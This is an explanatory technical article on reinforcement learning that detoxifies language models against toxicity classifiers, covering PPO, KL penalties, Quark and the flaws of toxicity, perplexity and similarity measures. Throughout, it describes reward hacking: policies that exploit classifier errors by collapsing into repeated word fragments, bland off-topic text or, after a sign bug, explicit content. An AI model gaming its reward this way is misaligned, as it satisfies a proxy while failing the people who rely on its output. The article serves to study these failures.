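# Detoxifying language models by reinforcement learning from toxicity classifiers: the cost in fluency and fidelity

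## Toxicity classifiers, rewards and the measures of what is lost

Detoxifying a language model means changing it so that it writes fewer insults, threats and slurs. Models need this because of their training data. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned English from 40 gigabytes of web text, and plenty of the web is abusive. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues gave five language models the openings of harmless sentences to complete. Depending on the model, 44% to 60% of those openings led to a toxic completion at least once in 25 tries.

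Some methods for detoxifying language models use reinforcement learning. The model writes text, an automatic classifier scores it for toxicity, and training shifts the model towards text with better scores. This lowers the toxicity scores, but they don't measure whether a sentence makes sense or whether a summary matches the conversation it summarises. A model can therefore score well by writing something dull, repetitive or irrelevant. Evaluating these methods means measuring both toxicity and the effect on fluency and fidelity. Researchers use automatic measures for both, and these have faults of their own.

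### The classifier and its training data

A toxicity classifier takes a text and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. Most classifiers in this field derive from data that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, collected and labelled. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, by Jigsaw's researchers Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation.

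Their main dataset is Civil Comments, about 1.8 million comments from a commenting plugin that closed in 2017. Readers posted them between 2015 and 2017 on about 50 English-language news sites, according to the dataset page of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. Crowd workers rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The label is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic. Comments usually had ten raters, though some had more than a hundred, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023).

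To train a classifier on this, researchers take a language model that already handles English, have it output a single number, and adjust it until that number is close to the label. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) does this with the smallest GPT-2. A comment that three raters in ten flagged has a target of 0.3, and the penalty is the squared difference between the model's output and that target.

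Note what a 0.3 is. It might be a mild jab, or it might be a remark that most people shrug at and a minority finds vile. The label does not distinguish the two. Nor did the raters see the comment to which a commenter was replying, so sarcasm and quotation reached them without their setting. And only 8% of the comments count as toxic, which matters for how one reads a score. (Classifiers of this kind also tend to give high scores to harmless text that mentions minority identities or that uses African American English.)

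### Perspective API and the open alternatives

The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw has run since 2017. A program sends it a text and receives a score. Gehman and colleagues describe the 2020 version as a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, with an AUC of 0.97. This means that, given a random toxic comment and a random harmless one, it ranks the toxic one higher 97 times in 100.

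That figure is for comments written by people, but reinforcement learning needs scores for text written by machines, for which there is less evidence. Three of the paper's authors judged 100 web documents and reached 88% pairwise agreement with Perspective, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 passages written by GPT-2, agreement was 80% and the correlation 0.65. These samples are small, but the drop suggests that Perspective may be less reliable on machine-written text.

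Researchers also disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability, because Jigsaw calibrates its model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalises the scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half not, which no real stream of text resembles. Suppose a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten such texts are toxic in the balanced set. In a stream like Civil Comments, where 8% of the comments are toxic, the odds are multiplied by 8/92, and the same score means a probability of about 44%. The ranking of texts is unaffected, and two models can still be compared on the same prompts, but the practice of calling every text that scores 0.5 or above "toxic" is harder to justify.

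Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing versions, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with a later version of the service. Around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. A difference between a new model's score and a rival's published score may therefore come from Jigsaw's update. Deng and Raffel rescored every rival method for this reason. Rescoring will soon be impossible, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

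The alternative is a classifier that researchers can download. Many are versions of RoBERTa, an openly available model for analysing text, trained further on Jigsaw's labels. Another, Detoxify, is the most used open substitute for Perspective, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions. A downloaded classifier does not change over time, and it can score thousands of samples in a training loop without a quota. But it keeps Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and any mistakes its raters made. Detoxify's documentation warns that swearing scores as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

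### From a score to a change in the model

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, describe text generation as a reinforcement learning problem. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next move. When the text is complete, the classifier scores it, and the policy receives a single number, the *reward*. In the simplest case, the reward is one minus the toxicity score.

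In an example with invented numbers, the policy is given the prompt "The referee walked over and" and samples the continuation "told him to calm down". The classifier gives it a toxicity of 0.05, so the reward is 0.95. Whether that is good depends on what the policy would have written anyway, so the method needs a baseline. Faal and colleagues use the reward for the greedy continuation, which is the text the same model produces when it always picks its most probable token. If the greedy continuation has a reward of 0.80, the sample's *advantage* is the difference, 0.15. Because the advantage is positive, training makes every token in the sampled sentence a little more likely in that position. If the policy had instead sampled "called him a useless idiot", with a reward of 0.10, the advantage would be −0.70 and training would make all those tokens less likely.

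All of them, including "called" and "him". The reward belongs to the whole sentence, and nothing in it identifies the offending word. What rescues the method is volume: over many samples "him" turns up in clean and abusive sentences alike and the pushes roughly cancel, while "idiot" goes down nearly every time. The rule, known as the *policy gradient*, is

average over samples of: Σₜ ∇ log π(xₜ | sₜ) · A

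where π(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of token xₜ after the text so far, sₜ, and A is the advantage. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that the quantity after it rises fastest.

If the policy samples "the the the the the", a classifier may well give it a toxicity of 0.01. The reward is then 0.99 and the advantage 0.19, which is higher than for the sensible sentence about calming down. The formula has no term that penalizes incoherent text.

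Plain policy gradients are also unstable, since one batch of lucky or unlucky scores can move the model a long way. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits the size of each update. For every sampled token it tracks a ratio r, the token's probability now divided by its probability at the moment of sampling, and it maximises

min( r·A , clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

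where "clip" holds r between the two bounds. Suppose "calm" had a probability of 0.10 and ε is 0.2, a common setting. With a positive advantage, the objective rises as training raises that probability, up to a ratio of 1.2, or a probability of 0.12. Beyond that it is flat and there is nothing more to gain from this sample. For "idiot", starting from 0.10 with a negative advantage, the incentive runs out at 0.08. The policy then writes new text and the process starts again from the new probabilities.

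Clipping limits how far the policy moves in a single round, but hundreds of small rounds can still carry it far from the original model. Most recipes therefore also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy diverges from a frozen copy of that model. A more recent variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the mean reward of several outputs sampled for the same input as its baseline. It subtracts this mean from each output's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use GRPO in *Text Detoxification* to train models that rewrite abusive comments.

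### Continuing a prompt and transforming an input

A model that continues a prompt has little content to preserve. "The referee walked over and" has thousands of acceptable endings, and the continuation only needs to be readable English that follows from the opening. Replacing one ending with a politer one therefore loses nothing that the task required.

When a model summarises a dialogue or rewrites a rude comment, the input determines what the output has to say. If someone writes that an idiot mayor wrecked the bus service, a useful rewrite keeps the complaint and removes the insult. "Thank you for your comment" is fluent and non-toxic, but it is useless as a rewrite because it omits the complaint. Researchers therefore need fidelity measures for these tasks that they can mostly do without when a model continues prompts.

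### Measures for continued prompts

RealToxicityPrompts is the standard test bed for continuation. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and scored them with Perspective. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and cut each one in half. The first halves became 100,000 prompts, with an average length of about twelve tokens. About 22,000 of the prompts score 0.5 or more on their own. The model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them.

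*Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2 has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic ones.

Both measures describe the worst of 25 continuations per prompt, so they don't show how often a reader would encounter toxic text. If every non-toxic prompt were equally risky and the draws were independent, a toxicity probability of 0.48 would require only about 2.6% of GPT-2's individual continuations to be toxic. Prompts aren't equally risky, so the true share will differ, but it is far below 48%.

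Measures based on the maximum also improve when a policy loses variety, even if its average continuation is just as toxic. Suppose each continuation of a prompt has a 2.6% chance of being toxic. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic is 48% if the model samples them independently, but only 2.6% if it writes the same continuation 25 times.

Papers therefore tend to report diversity alongside these measures. Deng and Raffel count the distinct *n-grams* (runs of two or three successive words) and divide by the length of the text. "It is fine it is fine it is fine" has nine words but only three different pairs, so it scores 0.33 on pairs, while nine words with no repeated pair score 0.89. A high score doesn't mean the text makes sense, since words picked at random from a dictionary would also score high.

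For fluency the usual measure is *perplexity*. A second language model, GPT-2 XL in Deng and Raffel's case, reads the continuation and assigns each token the probability it would have given that token at that point. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | prompt, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

If every token has a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Researchers treat lower perplexity as a sign of greater fluency, which works for garbled text because it is hard to predict. But repetitive text is easy to predict. Once a phrase has appeared three or four times, the scoring model may give each token of the next repetition a probability of 0.9, and the perplexity of that stretch falls to about 1.1, far below that of good prose. An apt but unexpected word raises perplexity. The useful comparison is with the same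 model's perplexity before detoxification, and a large change in either direction is a reason to read the text itself. Perplexity and distinct n-grams together would still not reveal that a fluent, varied paragraph was on the wrong subject.

### Measures for rewritten comments

For rewriting, Yu and colleagues use four measures that come from ParaDetox, a set of about 11,000 toxic sentences with rewrites by people.

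- STA, style accuracy, is 1 if a RoBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw data calls the rewrite non-toxic and 0 if it does not.
- SIM is the similarity between original and rewrite. A model trained on paraphrases turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and SIM is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, close to 1 for sentences that mean the same.
- FL, fluency, is 1 if another RoBERTa classifier, trained on sentences that carry labels for grammatical acceptability, accepts the rewrite, and 0 otherwise.
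- J, the joint score, is the product of the other three for each sentence, averaged over the test set.

Here are three rewrites of "This idiot mayor wrecked the bus service", again with invented but plausible values.

| Rewrite | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This idiot mayor wrecked the bus service. | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Thank you for your comment. | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| This mayor wrecked the bus service. | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |

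The copied insult scores perfectly on similarity and fluency, and the bland reply scores perfectly on non-toxicity and very well on fluency. Multiplying the three measures gives both a score near zero, so the average J for the three outputs is 0.95 divided by 3, or 0.32.

Averaging each column before multiplying gives 0.67, 0.65 and 1, whose product is 0.43. This is higher than the score from multiplying per sentence because the copy's perfect similarity still raises its column's average, even though the copy is unusable. Multiplying per sentence prevents a model from getting credit for non-toxicity on some sentences and for similarity on others.

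J is still affected by errors in the three models behind it, and the human rewrites in ParaDetox show how large these errors can be. Yu and colleagues scored those rewrites the same way and got 95.53 out of 100 for STA, 77.33 for SIM, 88.23 for FL and 65.36 for J. The fluency classifier therefore rejects nearly one in eight sentences that a person wrote as a clean version, perhaps because online comments are casual and the classifier was trained on tidier examples. Similarity looks like the bigger problem. BART, a text-to-text model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same pairs, has a SIM of 86.68 and a J of 66.40, above the human figure, even though its outputs pass the toxicity classifier less often (87.18). People reword freely when they clean up a sentence, which lowers SIM, while removing one swear word and leaving the rest alone barely affects it. A J above 65.36 therefore does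 not prove that a model rewrites better than a person.

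## Training GPT-2 with a toxicity reward, with and without a penalty for drift

In 2022, Faal and colleagues published Reinforce-Detoxify, a method they applied to the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and was already small by that year's standards. They trained the model with PPO, using a toxicity classifier for the reward and a KL penalty to keep the policy near the original GPT-2. They also trained it once without the penalty, and the generated text was clearly different.

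### A reward trained on six tasks

Toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of harmless mentions of minority groups because abusive comments in their training data often name the group they attack. Training GPT-2 with such a classifier as the reward would push it away from words such as "Muslim" or "gay", and it could learn to avoid mentioning whole groups of people.

Faal and colleagues tried to prevent this by training one network on six tasks. They used a 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a model of the same family as RoBERTa. It learned to separate toxic comments from non-toxic ones, to name the kind of toxicity (threat, insult, obscenity and so on), and to recognise which gender, religion, race or sexual orientation a comment mentions. The six tasks share BERT's parameters, but each has its own small output layer. They hoped that learning to recognise "Muslim" as a mention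 of religion would make the network less likely to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. The reward uses only the toxicity output.

For the toxicity task, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none had. This gave them 144,334 toxic and 1,264,764 non-toxic comments, but excluded nearly 400,000 in between, so the toxicity output was not trained on borderline cases.

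The classifier trained with the extra tasks had a precision (the share of flagged comments that really are toxic) of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a classifier trained on toxicity alone. Its recall (the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags) was 0.90, compared with 0.71. These figures pool all comments, but the extra tasks were meant to reduce false alarms on harmless comments that mention particular groups, and Faal and colleagues give no separate figures for those.

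### The penalty and the 18-nat target

The classifier's output is positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text. From it they subtract a penalty:

R = r − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here r is the classifier's reward, π(y|x) is the probability the policy assigns to continuation y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the frozen GPT-2 assigns to the same text. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence between the two models, measured in nats.

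In the earlier referee example, "Told him to calm down" had a reward of 0.95. With β at 0.1, if the policy makes this text ten times as likely as GPT-2 does, the logarithm is 2.3 and the deduction is 0.23, which leaves 0.72. "The the the the the" had a reward of 0.99. If the policy makes it a million times as likely as GPT-2 does, the logarithm is 13.8, the deduction is 1.38, and the total falls to −0.39.

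The method comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or a descriptive style in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They wanted the drift penalty to keep the outputs varied and the policy near text on which the reward model is reliable. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked their raters to judge only style. Detoxification relies on the penalty in the same way.

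Ziegler and colleagues found that two runs with the same β could finish at quite different distances from the original model, depending on the random seed. So in some experiments they fixed the distance and let β vary. Faal and colleagues adopted this, with a target of 18 nats:

e = clip( KL/18 − 1, −0.1, 0.1 )

β ← β · (1 + 0.1·e)

If the policy has drifted to 27 nats, KL/18 − 1 is 0.5. The clip cuts this to 0.1, so β rises by 1%, from its starting value of 0.1 to 0.101. At 9 nats, β falls by 1%. Because β can change by at most 1% per step, doubling it takes about 70 steps, and the policy can drift a good deal in that time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive β on a model of almost the same size. The reward began to fall midway through the run because the policy had drifted so far that the penalty outweighed everything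 else.

If Faal and colleagues measure their 18-nat target over the whole continuation, as Ziegler and colleagues do, a typical text from a policy at that target is about 66 million times likelier under the policy than under GPT-2. Over 20 tokens, that is a factor of about 2.5 per token. Ziegler and colleagues allowed less drift, aiming for 6 nats in one style task and 10 in the other, with continuations of 24 tokens. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), which also uses PPO with an adaptive β, discarded every run that finished above 20 nats because larger values had gone with repetitive text that exploited the reward. The comparison is rough, since divergence grows with the length of the text, but 18 nats looks close to the level at which others had problems.

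### Toxicity and perplexity after training

Faal and colleagues tested the result on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 20 continuations per prompt instead of the usual 25. They scored the continuations with Perspective, which is a different model from the reward classifier. This guards against the simplest kind of overfitting to the reward classifier, though both models derive from Jigsaw's work.

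The table includes their strongest competitor, DAPT, which simply continues GPT-2's ordinary training on non-toxic text.

| | GPT-2 | DAPT | Reinforce-Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | 0.642 | 0.487 | 0.174 |
| Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | 0.700 | 0.454 | 0.040 |
| Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | 0.357 | 0.287 | 0.118 |
| Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | 0.234 | 0.139 | 0.005 |

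With GPT-2, seven toxic prompts in ten led to at least one toxic continuation in 20 tries. After training it was one in 25.

The lead over other methods is harder to judge. DExperts, which adjusts GPT-2's token probabilities during generation, reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.684 on toxic prompts in this test, worse than untreated GPT-2. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that DExperts lowers that measure from 0.385 to 0.314 for the larger GPT-2. The prompts and models differ, but Faal and colleagues may not have run the competing methods as well as they could have been run. The drop in toxicity from untreated GPT-2 doesn't depend on how well they ran those methods.

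To test whether the gain held for text about particular groups, they used BOLD, a collection of 23,679 harmless sentence openings for measuring bias in language models.

| Prompts about | Toxicity probability, GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, after | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.525 | 0.022 | 71.18 | 77.69 |
| Men | 0.434 | 0.020 | 73.49 | 76.22 |
| European Americans | 0.374 | 0.018 | 83.58 | 83.28 |
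| African Americans | 0.447 | 0.018 | 83.44 | 78.23 |
| Asian Americans | 0.375 | 0.034 | 81.39 | 78.72 |
| Latino Americans | 0.430 | 0.020 | 81.12 | 74.17 |
| Religions | 0.453 | 0.020 | 71.18 | 95.06 |

Before training with the toxicity reward, GPT-2 was seven percentage points more likely to produce toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans. After training, that gap was gone. Prompts about Asian Americans then had the highest rate of toxic output, at only about one in 30.

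Perplexity stays within 10% of GPT-2's for six of the seven groups but rises by a third for religion. Faal and colleagues take this to mean that the text no longer resembled existing writing on religion, but they don't offer a cause. The figure is an average over 639 prompts about seven belief groups, from Sikhism to atheism, so we can't tell from it whether one of them is responsible. (GPT-2's perplexity is 71.18 for both religion and women, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.) They also write that their policy has better perplexity than DAPT for every identity, but in their own results DAPT's is lower for men (75.62) and religion (77.28).

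They describe the diversity of the text as comparable to GPT-2's but give no figures for it. The omission matters because a loss of variety would by itself improve both toxicity measures, and some loss would be unsurprising. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* lists a PPO result for the larger GPT-2 in which the proportion of distinct word pairs falls from 0.87 to 0.80. Perplexity also falls, from 25.57 to 14.27, but a drop that large hardly indicates better fluency.

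The sample outputs are perhaps more informative than the perplexities. Given "Two Asian girls are talking about", GPT-2 continued with sex, drug use and violence, while the trained policy continued with a film, its studio and the "remaining key players in the project". The policy completed a prompt ending in "it was someone being" with an adviser responsible for the team's budget. When a prompt described a woman as "full", the policy made her full of "enthusiasm and constructive interest" and useful for growing another company. These continuations are clean and more or less grammatical, but they read like press releases. Five examples can't establish a pattern, but a policy that wrote about business whatever the prompt would score well on toxicity and could keep an ordinary perplexity.

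Faal and colleagues had no human readers assess the output, though this could have settled the matter. All their evidence of quality comes from automatic measures and a few printed samples.

### Training without the penalty

For the comparison run, they removed the drift penalty from the reward and changed nothing else. They then gave the trained policy the same five prompts.

In one continuation, the girls were now talking about "success, the government said today" before the text began repeating the fragment "cour". Two others ended in strings of "prec" and "Recomm", which are word fragments from GPT-2's vocabulary. A fourth repeated "with the relationship" until it reached the token limit. The last never settled into a loop, but it included a nonsensical phrase about beginning the situation in the situation. None of this text is offensive, and a classifier trained on human-written comments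 has little basis for scoring it as toxic.

These five samples are the only published evidence from that run, which has no reported perplexity, toxicity score or count of collapsed continuations. The comparison therefore shows that collapse happened, but not how common it was, when it began, or whether a much weaker penalty would have prevented it.

Other work makes the result easier to believe. Ziegler and colleagues had published samples from a model trained without the penalty on a reward for positive sentiment, and those samples repeat "These" and "easily" in the same way. Two continuations of one prompt start with the same string of words. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, provides some evidence from human raters. They gave poor marks to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01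 to 0.02. Those numbers don't carry over to a toxicity classifier, because the right β depends on the scale of the reward, but there is probably still a right β with worse results on both sides of it.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why collapse is expected. If the only goal is a high average reward, any probability the policy gives to a lower-scoring text reduces that average. The optimal policy therefore writes the highest-scoring text every time, or chooses among several if they tie. Even if the classifier's scores matched human judgement exactly, the optimal policy would still always complete a given prompt with the same sentence. So the objective makes the policy repeat one text, and that text is "cour cour cour" because of the classifier's errors.

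### The optimum of the penalised objective

With the penalty in place the optimum has an exact form, and the derivation takes a few lines. Fix one prompt and treat each possible continuation y as a separate option. The policy has to assign probabilities π(y) that add up to one, and the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Add a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce the sum, differentiate with respect to π(y) and set the result to zero:

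r(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Neither β nor λ depends on y, so they can go into a constant:

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Taking the exponential of both sides gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) over all continuations, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the original model with each text reweighted by the exponential of its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation in this form. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a shorter check that π* really is the maximum. Substituting π* back in turns the objective into β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term is fixed, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

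Suppose GPT-2 can write only three continuations of a prompt. The first is toxic, with a probability of 0.3 and a reward of −2. The second is benign, with a probability of 0.6999 and a reward of +2. The third is gibberish that the classifier overrates, with a probability of 0.0001 and a reward of +4.

With β at 1, the toxic text has a weight of 0.3 · exp(−2), or 0.041. The benign text has a weight of 0.6999 · exp(2), or 5.172, and the gibberish has a weight of 0.0001 · exp(4), or 0.0055. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the second column of the table. The same calculation applies to the other values of β.

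| | GPT-2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 30% | 0.8% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| Benign | 69.99% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 24.1% |
| Gibberish | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 75.9% |
| Average reward | 0.80 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 3.52 |

When β is 1, nearly all the toxic text is gone and gibberish is still rare. When β is 0.2, the policy writes gibberish three times out of four. The change is abrupt because β appears in an exponent. Gibberish makes up about 10% of the output when β is 0.3 and overtakes benign text at about 0.23. Someone who tracked only toxicity and average reward would conclude that 0.2 was the best of the three settings.

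Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, which describes text before any information about toxicity. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of gibberish against benign text are 1 to 6,999. The classifier scores the gibberish 2 points higher, which multiplies those odds by exp(2/β). This factor is about 7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.2, so choosing a small β amounts to placing great confidence in the classifier.

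This reading explains why the penalised version can stay fluent and varied. Texts with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so if a thousand harmless continuations score the same, the policy should keep producing all of them. The reading gives little help with choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

Training may also fail to reach the optimum that the formula describes. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their sentiment task and found their policy well short of it after two million sampled continuations. Faal and colleagues used 150,000 (200,000 in another passage of their paper). A network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very small models, which choose each token from the previous one alone, with a pass-or-fail reward and a KL penalty. For all eight starting models, training made nearly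 every output pass the test, but the variety of outputs shrank towards nothing.

### Drift and the classifier's mistakes

The formula does not correct errors in r. If the classifier overrates a kind of text, the policy learns to write more of it, and the penalty only limits how much more. For example, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI once introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty still kept the text fluent. It did not control what the text was about. Raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt.

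A distance target can also allow a policy to collapse onto a single text. Such a policy's KL divergence from the original model is minus the logarithm of the text's probability under that model. In the three-text example, always writing gibberish gives a divergence of log(10,000), or 9.2 nats. A controller with a target of 18 would respond by lowering β, which lets the policy drift further. In general, 18 nats is enough for total collapse onto any text that GPT-2 would write once in 66 million attempts. Repetition may add fairly little divergence, since the first stray "cour" is improbable but GPT-2 gives each further one a higher probability. Faal and colleagues' samples suggest that their policy did not collapse in this way, but the target alone would not have prevented it.

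The penalty is also asymmetric. It grows when the policy writes text that the original model would rarely write, but, as *ARMOR* (2026) points out, it does not directly penalize what the policy stops writing. A policy that kept only 1% of GPT-2's output distribution, measured by probability, and left the proportions within that 1% unchanged would have a divergence of 4.6 nats. If that 1% were bland office prose, the policy's output would be rated very low in toxicity.

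A better choice of β might not solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the small models, and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. When they varied β, this score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, so a penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the small model's score without measurably raising the large model's. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds for toxicity, an unpenalised run that stopped in time might have been as good as Reinforce-Detoxify, but Faal and colleagues report no such run.

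*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, contains a more hopeful theorem, which splits the reward into true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution), relaxing the penalty leads to better and better text. If extreme errors are more common, a policy can earn an enormous reward while barely moving from the original model and without improving at all. That second case cannot arise with a toxicity score between 0 and 1, because the score is bounded. But the favorable result requires independence, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. A toxicity classifier surely does when its largest errors fall on text that no person would write, since that text also has the lowest quality.

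The classifier's mistakes therefore need a separate check. Researchers still use this kind of training as a test bed. *RL-IF* (2026), a recent example, trains a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a hate-speech classifier as the reward and a fixed KL penalty. To guard against gains that exist only on the training classifier, it scores the continuations with a second one. Judging by its name, this one was built for Danish, which makes it an odd choice for English text. Even a well-chosen second classifier would detect only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first, and neither is meant to detect nonsense.

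## Other ways to turn the score into a training signal: quantiles and sentence-level rewards

Faal and colleagues reduced each continuation to one number and fed it to PPO. Two later papers used Perspective API itself as the reward and changed how its score is used in training. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, sort continuations into groups by score and train the model to tell the groups apart. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, score the text after every sentence. Both papers trained GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, about six times as many as Faal and colleagues' model. Later researchers have moved the reward down to single tokens, or trained on the worst outputs instead of the average one.

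### Quark: sorting by score

Quark works in rounds. GPT-2 writes a continuation for each of 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scores them. The program sorts these texts by score and divides them into five equal quantiles. It adds a token to GPT-2's vocabulary for each quantile, puts the matching token in front of each prompt, and trains GPT-2 to predict the continuation by ordinary language modeling. In later rounds, GPT-2 writes its continuations after the token for the best quantile. The new texts join the pool, the program sorts everything again, and the best quantile becomes less toxic. After training, the user puts the token for the best quantile in front of every prompt.

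The quantity to maximise, averaged over the quantiles k and the texts in them, is

log π(y | x, k) − β · Σₜ KL( π₀(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, k) )

The first term is ordinary language-model training. The second is a KL penalty in the opposite direction to the one Faal and colleagues used. It averages over the tokens that the original GPT-2 would write, so it directly penalizes a policy that stops writing them, unlike the usual penalty.

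Only the rank of a score matters here. If a sensible sentence and a string of gibberish both land in the best quantile, they count equally, even if the gibberish has the better score. Abusive text stays in the training data too, and GPT-2 learns to write it after the token for the worst quantile. (Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the worst tokens before releasing a model.)

Each round also changes the model fairly little. If a prompt's samples fell evenly into the five quantiles and GPT-2 learned to imitate the best quantile perfectly, each text in that quantile would become five times as likely and the others would disappear. That is a divergence of log(5), or 1.6 nats, compared with the 18 nats that Faal and colleagues set as their target. However, the changes compound over successive rounds.

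### Toxicity, fluency and the comparison with PPO

Lu and colleagues tested on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations each. They also tested on WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas not used in training, and trained a PPO model with a KL penalty for comparison.

| | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts: expected maximum toxicity | 0.527 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| RealToxicityPrompts: toxicity probability | 0.520 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
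| RealToxicityPrompts: perplexity | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |
| RealToxicityPrompts: distinct pairs | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| WritingPrompts: expected maximum toxicity | 0.572 | 0.234 | 0.193 |
| WritingPrompts: toxicity probability | 0.610 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| WritingPrompts: perplexity | 12.99 | 15.49 | 14.49 |
| WritingPrompts: distinct pairs | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, perplexity rises by 10% with Quark and by 26% with PPO. Quark also has the lower toxicity, so it is better than this PPO model on both measures. It is less clear whether Quark is better than PPO in general, because the table has only one setting of each method, from one run. Lu and colleagues also describe a search over Quark's settings, including β and the number of quantiles, but not one for PPO.

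Their experiments with parts of the method removed are more informative about the trade-off. These figures come from a validation set.

| | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
| No KL penalty | 0.192 | 13.29 | 0.83 |
| Training on the best quantile only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Best quantile only, no quantile tokens | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

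Quark does not collapse without the KL penalty, whereas Faal and colleagues' policy ended in loops of word fragments when trained without one. A likely reason is that Quark imitates texts GPT-2 generated, most of which are sensible, and that an extreme score gives a text no extra weight.

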